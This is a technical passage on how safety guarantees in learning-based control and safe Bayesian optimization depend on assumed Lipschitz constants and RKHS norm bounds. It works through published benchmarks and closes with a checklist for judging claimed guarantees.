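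For the Gaussian kernel, a length scale that is too long can put the plant outside the space. As calculated in the section on physical knowledge, exp(−cx²) has a finite norm for the kernel exp(−(x − y)²) only if c is below 2. Suppose the plant is a single Gaussian bump of the correct width, with norm 1 under the correct kernel. If the user's length scale is 1.2 times too long, the norm is 1.06, and at 1.4 times it is 1.9. At √2 ≈ 1.41 times or more, the norm is infinite and no B is correct. A length scale that is too short never causes this, although the norm can grow by a factor of the square root of the error for each input variable. A length scale five times too short can multiply the norm by 2.2 with one variable and by 125 with six.

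### The wrong kernel

In another test, Fiedler and colleagues generated functions from a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and gave the algorithm a Gaussian kernel with the same length scale. These functions are not analytic, so they lie outside the Gaussian kernel's space. Yet the results looked essentially the same as with the correct kernel. They suspect that getting the length scale right matters more here than getting the kernel right. They compared how well the algorithm explored and gave no count of unsafe trials for this test, so it is weak evidence that using the wrong kernel is safe.

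If the plant is outside the space but everywhere within ε of a function with norm at most B, we can treat the difference as extra measurement error, as with the constant plant earlier. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026), a paper on finding the maximum of an unknown function, does this by adding ε√(N/λ) to the confidence width, where N is the number of measurements in the relevant region. For ε = 0.01, N = 100 and λ = 1, the added term is 0.1. The term grows with N because the difference, unlike random noise, may not average out.

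This repairs the proof but adds a constant that data cannot confirm, since the plant may be far from the space at a state nobody sampled. Fiedler and colleagues also warn that some methods for misspecified kernels may try unsafe settings, because these methods are designed to find good settings efficiently.

### A control benchmark from 2026

Teutsch and colleagues compared error bounds on a control task from Lahr and colleagues. The plant has one state variable x and one input u. Its next state is 0.5x + u − 1, which the controller knows, plus an unknown residual exp(−x²)sin(10x), which it learns from noisy measurements. The controller must choose u between −2.05 and 2.05 so that the next state is at least 0.05x, even with the largest error the bound permits. When the bound is too wide, no allowed input meets this condition. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states between −2 and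 2 for which some allowed input meets it.

The controller succeeded least often with Abbasi-Yadkori's bound. It did much better with the bound by Teutsch and colleagues and with an older one by Fiedler and two co-authors. The older bound was ahead by at most 1.1% with few data and fell behind as the data grew. When the noise had heavier tails, the controller's success rate reached 71.6% with the best bound, stayed at zero with two others, and fell to zero with a fourth after about 50 measurements.

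The benchmark compares how cautious the formulas are when B is a valid bound on the residual's norm. It isn't designed to test a wrong constant, but the printed value used in the simulations, B = 1, is too small. The residual alternates between peaks and troughs about 0.31 apart, while the kernel's length scale is 0.07, so the values at neighbouring extremes are almost unrelated under the kernel. The squared norm is therefore at least about the sum of the squared extreme values, which makes the norm at least 2.0. A Fourier transform calculation gives an upper limit of 2.4.

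The success rate wouldn't reveal this mistake. It counts states where the controller finds an input that satisfies the cautious condition, and a smaller B makes that condition easier to satisfy. The wrong assumption may also have done little harm. The residual never exceeds 0.98 in size, and in regions without data the band is at least ±1 around a mean near zero, so it contains the residual anyway. Between samples, the band isn't guaranteed to contain the residual.

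### Safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on B. Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), uses the Lipschitz constant L for the score, which SafeOpt already needs, and adds only a limit E on the measurement error.

The proof uses the lower envelope from the section on slope limits. If a trial at setting x gives the reading y, the score at x′ is at least y − E − L|x − x′|. LoSBO adds x′ to the safe set only if this lower bound is at least h. The starting setting is safe by assumption and every later addition has passed this test, so every trial is safe. No probability is involved. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a wrong kernel, length scale or β can only slow the search.

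In the simulations, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, and its average final score was 90.90%, compared with 82.45% for SafeOpt with the true norm. Most of its advantage probably comes from the first few trials. With E = 0.02, the value used in the simulations, one reading gives the starting score to within 0.03, while SafeOpt with the true norm needs a margin of about 1. This value of E is deliberately twice the true noise limit, because if E equaled the limit, a setting that is just safe could give a reading below the threshold and set off a false alarm.

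A variant called LoS-GP-UCB works without a grid of settings. Its safe set is a union of balls around the settings tried so far, and the algorithm searches each ball separately. On functions of one variable, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with the true norm. The experiments also included standard test functions with two, six and ten variables.

LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best setting that can be reached safely. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore in contrived cases, although they did not observe this. It also requires bounded noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 and we set the noise bound E to 0.3, there is a 2.7% chance that at least one of 20 readings is too high by more than E.

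LoSBO still needs a correct L. The simulations used an L found by computing the slope of the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody can do for a real machine. The proof guarantees the zero in the table when L is correct, and the simulations did not test a wrong value. The previous section's methods for estimating L would not help, because they need measurements, and here every measurement must already be safe. A shorter 2025 account by Fiedler and colleagues takes its results directly from the 2024 paper, so it adds no independent evidence.

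### When the slope limit is wrong

The same gap exists in planning with learned dynamics. The unsafe baseline of Knuth and colleagues ignores the error bound, which is a much cruder mistake than using a constant that is somewhat too small. But the effect of such a constant is easy to calculate.

Suppose the score is cos(πx) for settings between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0 and the readings are exact. Settings up to 0.5 are safe, and the true Lipschitz constant is π. If the user supplies L = 2 and the algorithm tries x = 0.4, the reading is 0.31, and the rule accepts every setting up to 0.4 + 0.31/2 = 0.55. The score there is −0.17, so a trial at that setting would be unsafe, even though L is about a third too small and the function is infinitely differentiable.

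The trouble arises because the function is steepest where it crosses the threshold. The same error would do no harm if the function were steep only far above the threshold. So an underestimate of L, like an underestimate of B, can pass many tests on random functions and fail on one particular plant.

An L that is too large does less damage than a B that is too large, at least without noise. With L = π, testing at the edge of the safe set gets within 0.01 of the boundary at 0.5 in two trials. With L = 10 it takes twelve, but the search never stops, because every reading above the threshold certifies some new settings. But with noise, a reading may certify nothing once the score is within E of the threshold, and on a grid the score must also exceed the threshold by L times the grid spacing.

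For a learned dynamics model, the effect of a wrong L depends on how much of the error bound comes from the term containing L. In the one-dimensional example of Knuth and colleagues, that term contributes only 0.070 of the bound of 0.186. If the residual's true constant were twice their value, the bound would have to be 0.256, and a planner that keeps 0.186 away from obstacles could be short by 0.070, more than a quarter of the distance it needs. If the model fitted the samples exactly, the whole bound would come from the L term, and the same error in L would leave the planner with only half the distance it needs.

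## How published guarantees obtain their constants

A theorem about a system known only through data usually assumes a valid Lipschitz constant or norm bound. To run an experiment, researchers need a number, which they can simply state, derive from the plant's equations, estimate from samples, or tune until the method works. The theorem covers the experiment only if that number is at least as large as the true constant.

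### Constants that come from the equations

Strong and colleagues, who search for safe sets from one-step measurements, assume a known Lipschitz constant L for the next-state map. They call this reasonable because many methods exist for estimating such constants from data, but their experiments use none of them. For the linear systems, L = 0.5837 is the norm of the matrix printed in the paper. For the nonlinear system, they use L = 4.05 without giving a source, and the printed equations give a steepest slope of 4.03. Both values are valid, so the theorem covers the experiments.

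An estimate from the samples would also have worked here. The steepest slope between any two of the 10,201 grid samples is about 3.90, and adding a 5% margin gives 4.10. But this is an easy case, with two state variables, exact measurements, a smooth polynomial plant and samples 0.02 apart.

Doubling L to 8.1 would make the certificate much harder to obtain. A sampled state on the edge of the safe set must land at least 0.115 inside it after one step, and the doubled L would raise that distance to 0.23 in a domain only 2 wide. Bringing it back to 0.115 would take a grid of 40,401 samples.

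Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks*, use noisy data to prove a stability property of a simulated network of 10,000 oscillators, namely that any two trajectories converge. For each oscillator, they search for a function S that measures how far apart two states are and shrinks at every step. They enforce the conditions on S at 100,000 sampled pairs of states and then apply the test used for barrier certificates. This test multiplies a combined slope of 4.277 by the covering radius of 0.1795 and adds the worst sampled value, μ = −0.9929. The result is −0.225, and a negative result proves the property.

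The combined slope depends on the plant's Lipschitz constant and on slopes computable from S. Zaker and colleagues argue that having to supply the plant's constant is "not overly restrictive" because it is the only unknown. In the experiment they assume 0.06, which is large enough, since their printed equations give 0.042 for the plant.

Doubling the assumed value of 0.06 changes the result only from −0.225 to −0.215, and the test passes for any value up to 0.66, eleven times the assumed one. The controller makes each oscillator's next state so insensitive to its present state that the plant's constant contributes less than 1% of the combined slope. So their remark is fair for this example.

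### What else the oscillator proof needs

The oscillator proof is much more sensitive to the covering radius, which has to stay below about 0.23. Each sample is two states and two inputs, six numbers in all, scaled to lie on a unit sphere. If the 100,000 samples were spread over this sphere at random, about 4% of the sphere would be farther than the stated radius of 0.1795 from the nearest sample. Roughly one point in 77,000 would be farther than 0.23, and the proof would not cover those points. The stated radius therefore requires carefully arranged samples, but Zaker and colleagues describe theirs as taken from trajectories.

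The proof also assumes that scaling the state and input by any positive factor scales the next state by the same factor. This property, called homogeneity of degree one, extends the result from the unit sphere to all states. The simulated oscillators have it because the controller cancels their cubic spring force exactly, which requires knowledge of the force. If 1% of the force remained, it would change the next state by at most 0.0001 on the unit sphere, far less than the noise limit of 0.01. But with the same remainder, an oscillator that starts at rest at position 2,000 would be near −8,000 two steps later. Zaker and colleagues suggest testing homogeneity by measuring the plant at proportional states. This would reveal the remaining force only if some of those states were well outside the unit sphere.

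The slope constant describes the measured map, which is the plant plus the noise, so the guarantee requires the noise to vary smoothly with the state. A calibration error might vary this way, but independent errors do not. With errors of up to 0.01, noise alone can produce a slope of 2 between readings taken at states 0.01 apart, three times what the certificate allows.

A small change to the proof removes the smoothness assumption. We first compare the plant at any state with the plant at the nearest sample, using the plant's own constant, and then compare the plant at that sample with its reading, using the noise limit. The total is the same as before. An engineer still needs a value for the plant's constant, and slopes between noisy readings estimate it poorly.

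### Constants that come from data

Zaker and colleagues claim a guarantee with confidence level 1 when the plant's constant is given. When it is not, they estimate it with a version of the reverse Weibull method that compares only nearby pairs of samples and adds a multiple of the standard error. The multiple is 1.28 for 90% confidence and 4.26 for 99.999%, and they show that it becomes infinite for 100%, so a constant from this estimator cannot support confidence level 1. If the fitted distribution fails its goodness-of-fit test, their algorithm takes more samples or changes the distance limit and tries again, which makes an eventual pass weaker evidence of a good fit.

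The table compares ten papers. Where a paper contains several experiments, the last column refers to one of them.

| Paper | Assumption | Source of the number | Does the theorem cover the experiment? | Effect of doubling the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and colleagues | Slope of the next-state map | Matrix norm; 4.05 stated without a source | Yes | Required inward movement rises from 0.115 to 0.23 |
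| Zaker and colleagues | Slope of the measured next-state map | Assumed | Yes, if the covering radius and homogeneity are right | Test still passes |
| Salamati and colleagues | Slope of the barrier conditions | Derived from an assumed limit on the room's slope | Yes, if that limit holds | About 2 million samples instead of 1 million |
| Wei and colleagues | Slope of the vector field | Estimated from the training data | Only if the estimate is high enough | For the robot arm, the bound grows by up to 19% |
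| Knuth and colleagues | Slope of the residual | Estimated, with a margin | Only if the estimate is high enough | In one dimension, the bound rises from 0.186 to 0.256 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Slope of the unmodelled part | Estimated | Only if the estimate is high enough | The search for a controller may fail |
| Jin and colleagues | Slope of the plant | Estimated from the steepest observed slope | Only if the estimate is high enough | The test rejects fewer wrong models |
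| Lederer and colleagues (2021) | Plant is a draw from a Gaussian process | Kernel parameters fitted under known derivative limits | Only if the fitted kernel suits the plant | Doubling the typical height of draws roughly doubles the band |
| Teutsch and colleagues | RKHS norm of the residual | Stated as B = 1 | No, the true norm is at least 2.0 | B = 2 may still be too small |
| Wenzel and colleagues | RKHS norm of a controller's output | Extrapolated from interpolants | Only if the extrapolation is right | The error bound doubles |

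The "yes" answers all belong to simulated systems whose equations or slope limits the researchers already had. These experiments show that a method works when given a valid constant, but they do not test the harder step of finding one for a real machine. The estimates from data could all be high enough, but the theorems do not establish this for the finite samples in the experiments.

### A fixed multiplier instead of a norm bound

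Gaussian-process methods often fold the constant into the multiplier β in the error bound βσ(x). Fiedler and colleagues found published implementations that fix β at 2, 3 or 4 instead of computing it from the norm bound B. In the running example with noise of R = 0.01, the noise contributes 0.64 to the β computed from B, so setting β to 2, 3 or 4 amounts to assuming that B is at most 1.36, 2.36 or 3.36.

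Under the exponential kernel with bandwidth 1, the function sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1 has norm 4.5, so even the largest of these values would be too small. With noise R = 0.1, the noise term alone is 6.4, and none of the three multipliers corresponds to any norm bound.

A multiplier β of 2 can be large enough for the bound to hold if the kernel's variance is large, because multiplying the kernel by 100 divides every function's RKHS norm by ten. A reader therefore needs the kernel's variance and length scale to judge β. When software fits both to the data, the implied limit on the plant's dynamics changes with every refit, even though β stays at 2.

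Scampicchio and colleagues describe another shortcut in predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead. Some methods cut off the tails of the Gaussian distribution and assume the model's error always stays inside the remaining range. Scampicchio and colleagues consider this accurate for predictions one step ahead, but not for several steps. For example, if the range contains each error 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 50 errors along a 50-step path stay inside it only about 8% of the time.

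Some proofs assume an error bound without giving a way to compute it. A survey by Scampicchio and colleagues cites one such stability proof, which postulates a bound that holds with high probability. A later paper extends this proof to models that change during operation. According to the survey, this extension is the only approach in Gaussian-process predictive control that combines such online learning with theoretical guarantees. The theorem may be correct, but an engineer cannot use it to choose a safety margin without finding the bound some other way.

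A norm bound B can also enter a calculation more than once. Koller and colleagues predict a region of possible next states by expanding around its centre. The error includes βσ at the centre and, for states away from it, the residual's Lipschitz constant times the distance. Both β and the Lipschitz constant can come from B, in which case doubling B doubles the Lipschitz term and can nearly double β. Scampicchio and colleagues call the method rigorous and computationally practical, but criticise it for relying on constants that are hard to evaluate and for being overly cautious because it uses one Lipschitz constant everywhere.

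### Is the premise acceptable?

Defenders of these guarantees call the premise mild, as Scampicchio and colleagues do for the assumptions behind a widely used norm-based bound. Yet they also write that such bounds depend on quantities that are usually unknown, including the largest possible RKHS norm, and that people typically choose β heuristically. These statements are compatible because assuming that a plant has some finite norm can be mild, at least for a rough kernel and a plant without jumps. The theorem also requires a numerical bound on that norm, which finiteness alone does not provide.

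They defend the heuristic on practical grounds, saying that the bounds are informative and very useful when β is chosen carefully. This is plausible for a controller that must perform well on average and has other protection against rare failures. The argument is weaker for a safety proof, because a band that is only usually wide enough does not satisfy the theorem's condition.

Padding an estimate replaces one assumption with another, because someone has to justify the padding factor. An engineer may find a factor easier to defend than a particular slope, especially after checking it on many similar machines with much denser data. Without such checks, the factor is a guess. Padding has little effect when the certificate barely depends on the constant, as with the oscillators, but with a norm bound it can prevent a cautious algorithm from starting.

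Defenders also point out that some assumption is unavoidable. Zaker and colleagues note that researchers in this field commonly consider only particular classes of systems, such as polynomial ones. But an assumption's popularity is no evidence that it holds for a given plant, and the question of which assumption to choose remains open.

Fiedler and colleagues use that choice, accepting a Lipschitz constant as a premise for safety but not a norm bound, because they see no practical way to derive one. Their objection is strong on current evidence. Neither norm bound in the table comes from knowledge of the plant, and one is too small even though the researchers knew the function's formula.

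The case for a Lipschitz constant is better, though it is much stronger for a pendulum than for a machine with hard contacts.

### What Lipschitz-based guarantees cost in samples

Samari and colleagues, who count a few hundred articles on data-driven verification and control, treat Lipschitz continuity, statistical arguments such as the scenario approach, and structural properties of the plant such as monotonicity as three foundations for a guarantee. They identify the central difficulty as extending conclusions from observed to unobserved behaviour, which all three approaches must do.

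Methods that divide the state space into cells need exponentially more computation as the number of states and inputs grows. Barrier certificates avoid this division when the plant's equations are known. If the equations are unknown and the guarantee rests on a slope limit, the number of measurements needed grows exponentially instead.

Using a system's structure can reduce the number of samples needed. The oscillator network has 20,000 state variables, too many to cover the state space with samples. Zaker and colleagues instead certify one oscillator at a time and combine the results through a condition that limits how strongly the oscillators affect each other. Homogeneity also lets them sample only the surface of a sphere, which removes one dimension. Even so, halving the covering radius for a single oscillator would take about 32 times as many samples, or 3.2 million.

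The savings depend on extra assumptions, which must also be justified. For a network, an engineer must know which subsystems influence each other, because an unrecorded connection would be missing from both the data and the condition that combines the certificates.

### What to check in a claimed guarantee

1. Find out which function the limit applies to. In the controlled linear example of Strong and colleagues, the next-state map has a constant of 0.58 if the input stays fixed, which is how they apply it, and 1.15 if the state and input vary together.

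2. Look for the domain on which the constant is valid, and check that the plant stays there or that the proof allows for it leaving. Their nonlinear plant has a constant of 4.03 when both state variables lie between −1 and 1, but 13.2 when they range from −2 to 2. In one step it can move from the corner (1, 1) to (−0.2, 1.9), outside the smaller square. Their method handles this by counting every state outside the square as unsafe.

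3. Look for the number itself. A Lipschitz constant means little without the units of the state variables, and a norm bound means little without the kernel, its height and its length scale.

4. Trace the number to its source. If it comes from the equations of a simulated plant, ask what would replace those equations on a real machine. If it comes from data, check how far apart the samples were and what margin the researchers added. A constant chosen because the certificate then succeeded has no independent support.

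5. Repeat the final calculation with the constant doubled. If the certificate fails, its validity depends on knowing the constant to within a factor of two. Where possible, calculate the largest constant for which it still holds. For the oscillators that value is 0.66, which an engineer can compare with a slope limit from mechanics without trusting the original estimate of 0.06.
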